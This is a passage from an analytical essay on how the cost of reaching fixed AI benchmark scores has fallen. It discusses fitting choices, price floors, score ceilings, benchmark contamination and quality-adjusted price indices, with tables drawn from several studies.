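The estimated rate also depends on how the line is fitted. On Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several programming languages, three fits to the same data give halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or cost declines of about 31x, 370x and 3,200x a year. The slowest rate comes from ordinary least squares, which treats the date as exact and attributes all the scatter to the cost. The fastest comes from treating the cost as exact and attributing all the scatter to the date, and the middle one divides the scatter between the two.

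For a straight-line fit, the ratio between the two extreme slopes equals *R*², the share of the variation that the line explains. Here it is 1.03/2.43, or 0.42, so the points are widely scattered and the choice between the slopes has a large effect. With an *R*² of 0.95, the slopes would differ by only 5%. The Aider data also lack many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores, so the true cost of those scores may have fallen further.

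The largest part of the gap probably comes from the choice of scores. Cottier and colleagues track scores that had just set a record, while Gundlach and colleagues' pooled estimate includes low scores that models had passed long before. For the highest scores alone, Gundlach and colleagues found a decline of 31x a year, which is much closer to 50x.

### High scores, low scores and age

Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score and found that the cost fell by 31x a year in the top band but only 1.7x a year in the lowest. At those rates, performance that cost a dollar would cost about three cents a year later in the top band and 59 cents in the lowest. No steady rate of decline fits the 40% to 60% band well, because its price dropped suddenly.

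In these figures, the cost of reaching high scores fell faster than the cost of reaching low ones, but models had also reached the high scores more recently. GPT-4 had scored between 33% and 39% in 2023, about a year before Gundlach and colleagues' data begin, so the scores in the lowest band were already old. Models first passed 60% during the period the data cover. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a score's level from the effect of its age.

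Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. When a model first reaches that level, the cost falls by 66% per quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7x a year. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for new performance, until competitors and better technology drive the price down.

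One of the longest series shows the same slowdown. It follows the token price of GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9%, in the data of Cottier and colleagues:

| Date | Cheapest model at 43.9% or above | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
| September 2022 | GPT-3, after a price cut | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 13B | $0.56 |
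| December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell 300-fold in the first two years (about 17x a year), then less than threefold in the next ten months (about 3.5x a year).

Price declines slow on average as a score ages, but other scores have not followed this pattern, and a single cheap model can interrupt it. On Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by having people vote between two answers, the price of matching GPT-4 fell from $37.50 to $6 in the first year. It then fell to $0.13 in 67 days, when Meta and Google released cheap models in the spring of 2024. Cottier and colleagues found that declines sped up after January 2024 even for scores that models had reached before then.

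CatalystNeuro's post describes the overall price decline as accelerating, which is compatible with Roodman and Bye's finding that the decline at each score slows as the score ages. If prices for new scores fall faster than prices for the previous generation of scores did at the same age, the average rate of decline across the market can hold steady or rise despite that slowing.

The effect of age is large enough to change a forecast. Suppose a newly reached score costs $1 per question. After two years, it would cost 0.6 cents if the cost fell at a constant 13x a year, about 0.02 cents if the initial rate of 75x persisted, and 4.5 cents at 4.7x, the rate for two-year-old performance. The highest forecast is about 250 times the lowest, though all three use rates from the same study.

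In a more realistic path, the cost initially falls 66% per quarter, and the rate of decline slows evenly, on a logarithmic scale, to 32% per quarter after two years. Over those two years, the cost falls about 350-fold, to 0.3 cents. After 18 months, it would have fallen about 136-fold. The 725-fold example is therefore steep even for a new score and does not represent the typical case. The 13x average is also a poor guide to any particular score unless that score's age is close to the average age in the data.

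### Comparison with other technologies

According to Roodman and Bye, AI costs seem to have fallen faster than those of any other transformative technology. They put the rate at four times that of DNA sequencing, six times that of computing, 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity. These multiples compare rates of decline on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to comparing halving times. Battery costs, for instance, fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or 1.15x a year, so they halved roughly every five years. At 13x a year, AI costs halve every 3.2 months, about 18 times as often.

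The other multiples convert in the same way:

| Technology | Annual reduction factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 13x | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | about 1.9x | 13 months |
| Computing, 1940 to 2001 | about 1.5x | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries, 1991 to 2024 | about 1.15x | 5 years |
| Electricity, the century to 1973 | about 1.05x | 15 years |

The electricity rate is an average over a century, including decades when electricity was a mature industry, while the direct AI data cover about three years. As TechSpot points out, the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, so the comparison leaves out later changes in both.

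A deeper difficulty is that benchmark scores are not uniform units like kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour was the same physical quantity in 1900 and in 1973, and its price falls at the same rate whether a household buys one or a thousand. But two models that each score 40% do not add up to one that scores 80%, and the measured rate of cost decline changes with the score the analyst picks. Huxiu calls the "price of thought" more of a research programme than a mature unit of measurement, and adds that it is not the price of real work.

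DNA sequencing is a closer parallel, because a genome read to a stated accuracy is a fixed result. But the sequencing series, like the other non-AI series, tracks the price of something customers actually bought. Nobody needs the answers to GPQA Diamond, which are already known, so the link between the price of a GPQA score and the price of something useful is an assumption.

The electricity series also follows a single product as it ages over a hundred years, whereas the AI average keeps adding newly reached scores, whose costs fall fastest. Even so, on Roodman and Bye's figures, the cost of two-year-old AI performance still falls by 4.7x a year, much faster than the cost of DNA sequencing. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of the lowest GPQA scores fell by 1.7x a year, slightly more slowly than the cost of sequencing.

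## Is the measure immune to ceilings?

Falling cost looks like a way round saturation. The argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark score has a maximum.
2. The cost of reaching a chosen score has no matching limit.
3. The cost therefore keeps moving after scores have stopped.
4. That movement is progress of the kind that scores used to record.

Any test scored in percentages has a maximum, and faulty questions put the practical limit below 100%. But some benchmarks, such as Chatbot Arena, use ratings that can rise indefinitely. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that the same skill can be measured on a closed scale or an open one. Chess programs can keep getting stronger, and their ratings against each other would show it, but their results against the world champion would not, because any cheap phone already wins. A ceiling is therefore a property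 of the scale, and another scale for the same skill may not have one.

### GPT-4's score on MMLU

The best evidence for the argument comes from the price data that Cottier and colleagues published at Epoch AI. GPT-4 scored 86 on MMLU in March 2023, already close to the practical maximum. The cheapest models to match it since then were:

| Date | Cheapest model at 86 or above | Score | Price per million tokens |
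|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 87 | $15.00 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 87 | $7.50 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | $2.19 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88 | $0.18 |

In 23 months the scores changed by only two points, while the price fell 208-fold, or about 17x a year. $37.50 bought a million tokens at the start and more than 200 million at the end.

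The series looks open-ended only on a logarithmic axis. In dollars, 95% of the fall had happened by 23 May 2024. The last step, from $2.19 to $0.18, was a twelvefold cut but would hardly show on a dollar chart. Prices have a floor at zero, just as scores have a ceiling at 100%, but a price can keep halving, and a logarithmic axis shows every halving as the same drop.

Measuring the fall in cost as a ratio makes sense for a company that spends millions on tokens, since each halving of the price lets it do twice as much with the same budget. It makes less sense for someone who asks ten questions a day, because a fall from a hundredth of a cent per question to a thousandth makes no practical difference to them.

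### Where prices stop falling

The lowest price of a model matching GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 fell from $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of about 3.5x a year, compared with about 12x a year for the line Cottier and colleagues fitted to the whole series. At 12x a year, the October price would have been $0.025. No cheaper model that matched the score had appeared by early February 2025, when the data end.

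Comparing three MMLU thresholds over the same 13 months suggests why:

| Threshold | Lowest price, 1 January 2024 | Lowest price, 5 February 2025 | Fall | Score of the cheapest model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9 | $0.20 | $0.07 | 2.9-fold | 75 |
| 68 | $0.75 | $0.07 | 11-fold | 75 |
| 86 | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83-fold | 88 |

At the start of 2024, a score of 86 cost 75 times as much as a score of 43.9. A year later it cost 2.6 times as much, and a score of 68 cost no more than a score of 43.9. Prices converge in the same way across all 21 series in Epoch AI's data, which start between $2 and $60 and end between $0.07 and $0.18. A floor under prices would produce this pattern.

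One likely cause is the size of the models. From December 2023 on, every model that set a new low price for a score of 43.9 on MMLU was small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Smaller models are cheaper to run, but a model needs some minimum size to reach a given score. Companies also have little reason to host a model that barely reaches 43.9, because it has few uses and few customers want it.

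Run cost has a floor of its own, because the model must at least read the question. Even if it answers with a single letter, the cost per question can't be lower than

tokens in the question × input price per token.

For a 300-token question at $0.07 per million tokens, this floor is about $0.00002. Roodman and Bye put the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.0004 per question, about 19 times as much. If the cost kept falling at their average rate of 13x a year, it would reach the floor in 14 months. At 4.7x a year, their rate for two-year-old performance, it would take 23 months. After that, only cheaper tokens, not shorter answers, could lower the cost further.

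List prices also make it somewhat harder for the measure to keep falling. A seller has to cover billing and network costs that don't shrink with the model. Many sellers also quote in whole cents, so the smallest possible cut from seven cents is 14%. If a company made access free, the series would end, because zero has no logarithm.

Chips get cheaper and hosting software improves, so a price that has reached any of these floors probably keeps falling, but at the slower pace of computing costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the lowest GPQA scores fell by 1.7x a year. That would fit this explanation, since the cost of computing fell by about 1.5x a year in the long historical series.

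Prices of open-licence models, which any company may host, support the same conclusion. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* compares the lowest prices for reaching several MMLU scores and finds that they fell much less among open-licence models than among all models, and at rates that varied less from score to score.

### Evidence that prices keep moving

Cottier and colleagues found that costs fell faster after January 2024, including for scores that models had reached earlier. This is the main evidence against floors, because if the costs of reaching old scores generally hit floors, their decline should have slowed.

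But the decline sped up where prices still had far to fall. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond was $15 per million tokens at the start of 2024 and fell 125-fold by December. The price of scoring 43.9 on MMLU was already down to 20 cents, and its decline did not speed up. Price floors therefore seem to matter late in a series. Until then the decline can still speed up, so a steep recent trend is not evidence that the floor is far away.

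Zhu's quality-adjusted index of token prices shows a more recent pause, with an estimated net rise of 0.05 log points between January and July 2026 (interval −0.19 to +0.28). Half of the total change since January 2025 came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano first entered the price data. In the months with the largest changes, the prices of models already on sale hardly moved.

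This pause was in the average model's price per token. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond still reached a new low that July, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Zhu's result therefore does not refute the claim that costs keep falling after scores stop rising, but it shows that the fall depends on new models.

### Improvement above the threshold

The price of reaching 43.9 on MMLU nearly stalled in 2024, but the cheapest models that qualified kept improving. In December 2023 the cheapest was Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.3. In October 2024 it was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored 75. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 27% and 67%. The series leaves out this improvement and records only that the price fell from $0.20 to $0.07.

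Over the same months, the price fell much more at a higher threshold. Of the models that Epoch AI's data place in 2023, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo clearly reached 75 on MMLU, and the cheaper of the two cost $15. By October 2024, a model that reached 75 cost $0.07, over 200 times less. The same model also set the final price at the lower threshold, where the fall was only threefold.

The surplus above the threshold and the price floor are probably connected. Once a small model sells for close to the lowest price worth charging, its developer can still compete by making it better at that price. Progress then raises the model's score further above the threshold. A flat cost series is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped, just as a flat score near 100% is.

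Analysts can respond by raising the threshold, as Cottier and colleagues do each time a model sets a record score. On MMLU, the thresholds with enough data for a trend are 43.9, 64.8, 68, 86 and 87. The last two are only one point apart, and there is little room above them. Once scores reach the ceiling, analysts need a harder benchmark to raise the threshold further. Tracking costs therefore also requires new benchmarks, though not as soon as tracking scores does.

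Zhu's index does count the surplus. It uses a regression to estimate how prices change when capability, as measured by 64 benchmarks, is held constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price of the models in the index rose by 0.07 log points a year, so the whole decline in the quality-adjusted price came from better models. That price fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, in Zhu's main estimate, and by between 0.34 and 0.89 log points under other treatments of measurement error.

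An analyst who credits all improvement has to measure all of it, so ceilings become a problem again. Zhu links older and newer models through ten benchmarks, and had to leave out any on which recent models' scores no longer differed enough. A fixed threshold is cruder, but it only requires knowing whether each model reached the score.

### The top of the scale

A cost series can't start until some model reaches the threshold. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scores 12%, so the cost of scoring 15% or 50% is infinite and will stay infinite until a model reaches that score, however much models improve in the meantime.

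Spending more on running existing models won't always raise their scores. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that further reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, lets models do tasks that earlier ones could not do however much was spent on running them. On a new, hard benchmark, the score is a better measure of progress than the cost of reaching a fixed score, which becomes informative only after the score has moved.

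The opposite problem appears near the maximum, where a threshold depends on very few questions. In OpenRouter's November figures for GPQA Diamond, 94.4% cost $0.02 per question and 96.5% cost $0.095, almost five times as much for four more correct answers out of 198. Evaluators' scores for the same model can differ by more than that. Across the 33 models that both Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis had tested on GPQA Diamond, the average difference was 2.9 percentage points, or nearly six questions. Those models were older and scored lower, so chance affected their results more, but four questions is still a weak basis for a fivefold difference in price.

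Taking the minimum makes this worse, because it favours models that score above their true accuracy by chance. Suppose a cheap model's true accuracy is 94% and the threshold is 96.5%, or 191 correct answers. If each question is an independent draw, the model has a 9% chance of reaching the threshold. With ten such models, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 60%. The measured cost then drops to that model's price, although none of the ten has a true accuracy of 96.5%. This calculation overstates the problem for models that miss the same questions every time, but the error from taking the minimum always lowers the measured cost.

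Faulty questions set a harder limit. If 4% of the answer key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96%. To reach 96.5%, a model would have to reproduce some of the question writers' mistakes, and the cost series would measure the cost of matching those mistakes.

A lower threshold, say 75%, avoids most of these problems, since a handful of disputed questions rarely decides whether a model reaches it. But the cost of reaching a lower score falls to the price floor sooner. A useful threshold is therefore low enough to avoid the noise near the top of the scale but high enough that the cost of reaching it can still fall.

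### Counting nines

Another way round saturation is to leave cost out and stretch the top of the score scale. If ε is the error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, its reliability on this scale is

*N* = log₁₀(1/ε).

An accuracy of 90% gives *N* = 1, 99% gives 2 and 99.9% gives 3, so engineers call *N* the "number of nines". Like the logarithm of cost, *N* has no maximum, because an error rate can keep halving.

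Applied to GPQA Diamond, the new scale removes the apparent slowdown up to early 2026:

| Model | Released | Score | Gain in points | Nines | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.25% | – | 0.30 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.23% | 23.0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.61% | 12.4 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.45% | 9.8 | 1.34 | 0.50 |

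The releases are six to eight months apart. Each gain in points is smaller than the one before, but the last gain in nines is the largest.

Fogelson and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the scale. Let *L* be a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and suppose that it gets each token of an answer right with probability e^(−*L*). If the answer has *T* tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability e^(−*LT*). For small errors, ε is then roughly *LT*. Earlier research found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, *C*, so that *L* = *AC*^(−α), where *A* and α are constants. Putting the two together gives

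log(1/ε) ≈ α log *C* − log(*AT*).

Every doubling of training computation therefore adds the same small amount to the scale, however high the score already is. With a standard estimate of α, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation. By that formula, the gain of half a nine from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed about 1,800 times as much computation in six months, so most of it must have come from other sources, such as better training methods or longer reasoning.

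On a real test, though, the scale of nines does have a ceiling. A model that misses one of 198 questions scores 2.3 nines, and one that misses none has an infinite score. Zhu uses a related scale, the logit, and has to lower perfect scores to 99.9% by hand to avoid infinite values. Single questions also change the score a lot near the top. Going from two misses to one adds 0.30 nines, as much as going from 0% to 50% correct.

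Faulty questions matter even more here than for cost. If 4% of the answer key were wrong, a model that knew everything would score only about 1.4 nines, barely above Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, released five months later, scores 1.32, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Epoch AI's broader capabilities index rates it well above that model. Rescaling made visible the progress that percentages had hidden, but it did not remove the ceiling.

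Counting nines works better than cost when a test has many questions and a reliable answer key, and when rare errors matter. MMLU has 15,908 questions, enough to distinguish 99% from 99.5%, a difference of about 80 errors. But Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of its questions are faulty. If that is right, about a thousand questions are faulty, too many for a difference of 80 errors to be meaningful.

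Rare errors matter most in long tasks. If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. It has an even chance of finishing about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Gaining the last few points of the score can therefore greatly increase how much work someone can hand over, even though the gain looks negligible. For this reason, METR notes that a rise from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%.

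Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice between the two measures with two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, and once it is high enough, the main thing left to improve is the price, so the cost of a fixed score suits her. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible. Every further cut in the error rate helps him, so the number of nines in the success rate suits him better.

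### How much immunity is left

Cost can keep a saturated benchmark informative for some years longer, depending on how far the cost is from its floor. The MMLU 86 series began at $37.50, about 540 times the lowest price in the data. Falling 17x a year, it would take a little over two years to reach that price, and the data ended after nearly two. The top GPQA Diamond score cost $0.095 per question in November 2026, roughly 4,500 times the cost of only reading the question at $0.07 per million tokens. At 13x a year, that leaves a little over three years, or somewhat longer if the decline slows with age or token prices fall further.

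During that time, changes in cost provide information that scores no longer do, as long as the threshold lies below the disputed questions. But they only partly reflect the kind of progress that scores used to measure. Rising scores meant that models could answer questions they had previously got wrong, whereas a falling cost means that cheaper models can match a score that better models had already reached. It doesn't measure what either can do beyond that score.

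## Does a fixed score hold quality fixed?

Comparing the cost of a score at two dates makes sense only if the models that reached it were equally good. A lookup table is an extreme case where they would not be. The answer key for GPQA Diamond's 198 questions fits into 50 bytes, and a table that also held a short code to recognise each question would take up less than a kilobyte. It would score 100%, higher than any model on sale, because it would get credit even on questions where the key is wrong. It would cost almost nothing to run but could not do anything except answer those questions. If someone sold it, the cost of reaching any score on GPQA Diamond would immediately fall to almost zero.

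An analyst would exclude a lookup table of GPQA answers by hand. A small language model that memorized the same answers in training is harder to exclude, because it writes emails as well as other small models do and only its GPQA score is unusually high. On a chart of the lowest price of reaching a given GPQA score, it would look like a breakthrough.

Looking for the cheapest model makes the problem worse. Suppose a model's score *s* is the sum of its general ability *a* and an advantage *b* specific to this test, and sellers charge more for *a* but not for *b*. To reach the threshold *s̄*, a model needs an ability of only *s̄* − *b*, so the cheapest qualifying model tends to be the one with the largest *b*. A single inflated score can set the minimum price, even though it would have little effect on an average over many models.

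The MMLU prices that Cottier and colleagues collected indicate how large the effect could be. On 1 January 2024, a score of 68 cost $0.75 per million tokens and a score of 86 cost $15. If the seller of the cheaper model had trained it on enough MMLU questions to raise its score to 86, the cost of an 86 would have fallen by a factor of 20, though buyers could do no more with the model than before. By February 2025 the two scores cost $0.07 and $0.18, so the same training would have lowered the cost by a factor of only 2.6. Inflated scores therefore distort a series most in its early years, when high-scoring models cost many times more than lower-scoring ones.

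### Test questions in training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include test questions from published benchmarks. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident. MMLU was exposed to it from the start because its questions came from free websites.

If contamination raised every model's score equally, it would lower the measured cost at every date and have little effect on the rate of decline. The measured rate becomes too high when contamination raises the scores of later models in a series more than those of earlier ones. This may have happened in the series for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. The test came out on 20 November 2023, according to Zhu's list of benchmarks. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the first two models in the series, are older than that and can't have trained on the published test. The four cheaper models that followed could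 have, though nothing in the price data indicates that any of them did.

Zhu looked for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on a common scale of capability. The preferred test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication. If the later models do better on the benchmark than their results elsewhere predict, they may have seen the questions. But seven of the ten benchmarks are older than nearly all the models, leaving few earlier models for comparison. GPQA Diamond has seven scores from models that predate it, and MMLU has none.

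As a substitute, Zhu compared models from different calendar years, correcting for scores near the ceiling. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data behaved differently from one year to another: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), and three older tests of common sense and simple science, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. For example, training in step-by-step reasoning may have helped more on some subjects than on others.

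The results also depend on which test is used. The before-and-after comparison could be run on only three benchmarks, and it flagged all three, including two that the calendar-year comparison did not flag. Only one of the ten benchmarks, MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics problems), has no flag, and only the calendar-year comparison could be run on it.

A developer can also tune a model towards a benchmark without using its questions, for example by training on similar problems in the same format or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to build meaningful benchmarks. Developers of cheap models may have a growing motive to tune them this way. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index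 Report 2026* (2026), competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and real-world usefulness as the gap between the top models narrows.

Tuning a model for a benchmark sometimes improves the underlying skill. A model trained on chemistry problems to raise its GPQA Diamond score may well become better at chemistry. But a single score can't show whether a model is good for its price only at chemistry or at everything.

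### Equal scores, different abilities

Direct comparisons of cheap and expensive models with equal scores are rare. The best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

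Kelly and colleagues report the usual score, the share of single tries that are correct. They also estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. A lookup table with answers to only the 136 original questions would score 25% on single tries and zero on groups.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly, but on average they got 85.8% of groups right all sixteen times. Small differences in the usual score widen on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Neon by one point on single tries (97.8% to 96.8%) and by almost seven points on groups (92.4% to 85.8%). A buyer who needs the same task done correctly every time would notice that difference, although the two models would look nearly tied on a leaderboard.

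Even so, the drop is smaller than it would be if errors fell at random. In that case, a model that scores 96.8% on single tries would get a question right sixteen times in a row only 59% of the time, because 0.968¹⁶ is 0.59. Models do better than that because they get some questions wrong on every try and others right on every try.

Models that tie on single tries also come out close on groups, and small models are no exception. The clearer differences are between kinds of task. Claude Fable 5.1 belongs to Anthropic's flagship line, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are among the small, fast models in the study:

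| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tries correct | 85.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Groups right sixteen times out of sixteen | 49.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| – mathematics and symbols | 70.8% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| – reasoning and language | 81.5% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| – space and position | 33.4% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| – vision | 30.5% | 29.2% | 26.1% |

The three models are almost level in three of the four categories, but the large model is far ahead in reasoning and language, which includes common sense and implied meaning. A buyer who relied on the overall score would treat the three models as interchangeable, and a mathematics-only test would support that.

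The reasoning category has only 18 groups, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% intervals for Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5 don't overlap, but those for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash do. Fable 5.1 also refused to answer 1.9% of the time, and its overall lead would have been larger without those refusals.

Two models can also reach nearly the same score with different strengths. Gemini 4 Carbon, set to reason only briefly, got 63.1% of groups right, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 63.0% at its maximum setting. But Carbon got 55.1% in mathematics and 66.8% in vision, while Opus 5.5 got 75.2% and 51.5%. Cutting Carbon's reasoning had lowered its score by 42 points in mathematics and only three in vision. This matters for the newest cost estimates because Roodman and Emberson count strong models on short reasoning among the cheapest ways to reach a modest score. Such a model may match an older one's total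 but be much worse at problems that need long reasoning.

Small models also make mistakes of their own. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and five small models produced 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

The model also behaved somewhat like the lookup table. In about 8% of its wrong answers, it either gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though a key detail had been changed, or accepted a false premise.

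Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

### Evidence that cheap models really are better

Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the fall in cost. The price of matching GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena fell nearly as far as prices on GPQA Diamond, and in less time. Chatbot Arena users write their own questions and vote on the answers, so developers can't memorise the questions in advance. Users may, however, vote for answers with a pleasant style.

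Similarly, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on GPQA, on MMLU and in people's votes. Model rankings also agree fairly well across tests. The median rank correlation between pairs of the ten benchmarks in Zhu's audit is 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings.

A buyer can usually predict a model's scores on other tests fairly well from its score on one. But a correlation of 0.81 allows exceptions, and the fixed-score cost depends on the cheapest model that reaches the score, which is more likely than most to be an exception.

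Buyers' behaviour also suggests that one number doesn't capture quality. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked which models customers used on OpenRouter's marketplace. In programming, a leading model's share of use halved in about nine weeks as newer models arrived. In role-play, halving took seven months, and in translation the share didn't fall at all. What benchmarks measure seems to matter much more to programmers than to people who want a translation.

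### How economists hold quality constant

Statistics offices met this problem long ago with computers, because the models on sale change from year to year. One solution is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each product already on sale and averages the changes. A new product joins the comparison only in its second month, so even if it offers twice the quality at the old price, its arrival doesn't change the index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index, according to Zhu.

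The alternative is a hedonic index, which uses regression to separate price changes from quality changes:

log(price) = α + β × quality + δₜ + error.

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for each additional unit of quality, and δₜ is the price level in month *t* for products of the same quality. The index tracks changes in δₜ.

A market with four hypothetical models shows how the methods differ:

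| Model | Quality | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Small | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| Old Large | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| New Small | 2 | not on sale | $2 |
| New Large | 3 | not on sale | $8 |

The matched-model index does not change, because both old models keep their prices, but the cost of a quality of 2 falls by 75%, from $8 to $2.

The hedonic index falls by 34%. In the regression, one more unit of quality multiplies the price by about 2.3. Average quality rises by half a unit, from 1.5 to 2, which would multiply the price by about 1.5 (the square root of 2.3). The average log price stays the same, so buyers pay 1/1.5, or about 66%, of the earlier price for the same quality.

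The hedonic index falls less than the fixed-quality cost because Old Large is still listed at $8, although New Small is just as good for a quarter of the price. If the sellers withdrew both old models in month 2, the hedonic index would also fall by 75%.

Both results depend on the quality figures. Suppose that New Small's true quality is 1 and that it scored 2 by memorising answers. Correcting the figure eliminates the 75% fall in the cost of quality 2, but only reduces the fall in the hedonic index from 34% to 19%.

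### Zhu's index

Zhu applied both methods to AI models, using 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. The prices cover 3,208 models from 86 providers and come mostly from archived web pages. Only about 500 models have both a price and enough scores to be included in the hedonic index.

To measure quality, Zhu combines the scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability figure for each model:

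logit(score) = *a* × (capability − *d*) + error.

Each benchmark has its own difficulty *d* and a parameter *a*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model's capability can therefore be estimated even if it was never tested on the same benchmarks as other models.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index, which follows existing models, fell by 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index therefore understates the decline in log points by about 86%. Zhu notes that economists found matched-model indices also understated the decline in microprocessor prices once makers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

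The whole decline happened in 2025, when the index fell by 0.81 log points between January and December. It didn't fall from January to July 2026. A first version of the paper ran to August 2026 and put the decline at 0.73 log points a year. That estimate included a sharp fall in August, which reflected a change of source, because Zhu had taken that month's prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The median price of the models listed in both July and August hadn't changed.

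Effective prices fell soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI's had dropped 38% and Anthropic's 22% since 1 August, though these figures are not adjusted for quality.

The index uses prices per token, so it can overstate how much a new model saves buyers. The largest monthly fall came in September 2025, and Zhu attributes 43% of it to GPT-5 Nano. That model's token prices are very low, but in Vals AI's tests it cost more to run on GPQA Diamond than GPT-4.1 Mini because its answers were long.

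### Same ranking, different rate

Capability figures are estimates, so Zhu calculated the index in three ways, each handling the errors differently. The main method draws twenty plausible values of each model's capability and averages the results. This makes the link between capability and price look weaker than it is, and so probably understates the decline. The second treats the best estimate as exact. The third, regression calibration, moves the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

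Zhu then repeated all three without the six benchmarks that the calendar-year test had flagged:

| Treatment of error | Fall per year, all ten linking benchmarks | Fall per year, without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main estimate) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

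The rates are in log points, with 95% intervals, and range from a fall of 29% a year to a fall of 59% a year. Leaving out the six benchmarks clearly slows the decline under regression calibration and when the best estimate is treated as exact. Under the main treatment, the change is too uncertain to establish that the decline slows.

The two versions of the capability scale rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The rate still changes because a price index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. When the best estimate is treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs 2.7 times as much on the full scale, but only 1.6 times as much without the flagged benchmarks. Models improved by about one and a half standard deviations on both scales, but each step of improvement counts for about half as much in the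 index without the flagged benchmarks.

Analysts often defend a benchmark by showing that it ranks models in the same order as other tests. Zhu's result means that such agreement doesn't guarantee that the measured rate of price decline is correct. The result doesn't prove contamination, though, because the list of suspect benchmarks comes from the same audit.

### Why the indices fall more slowly than 13x a year

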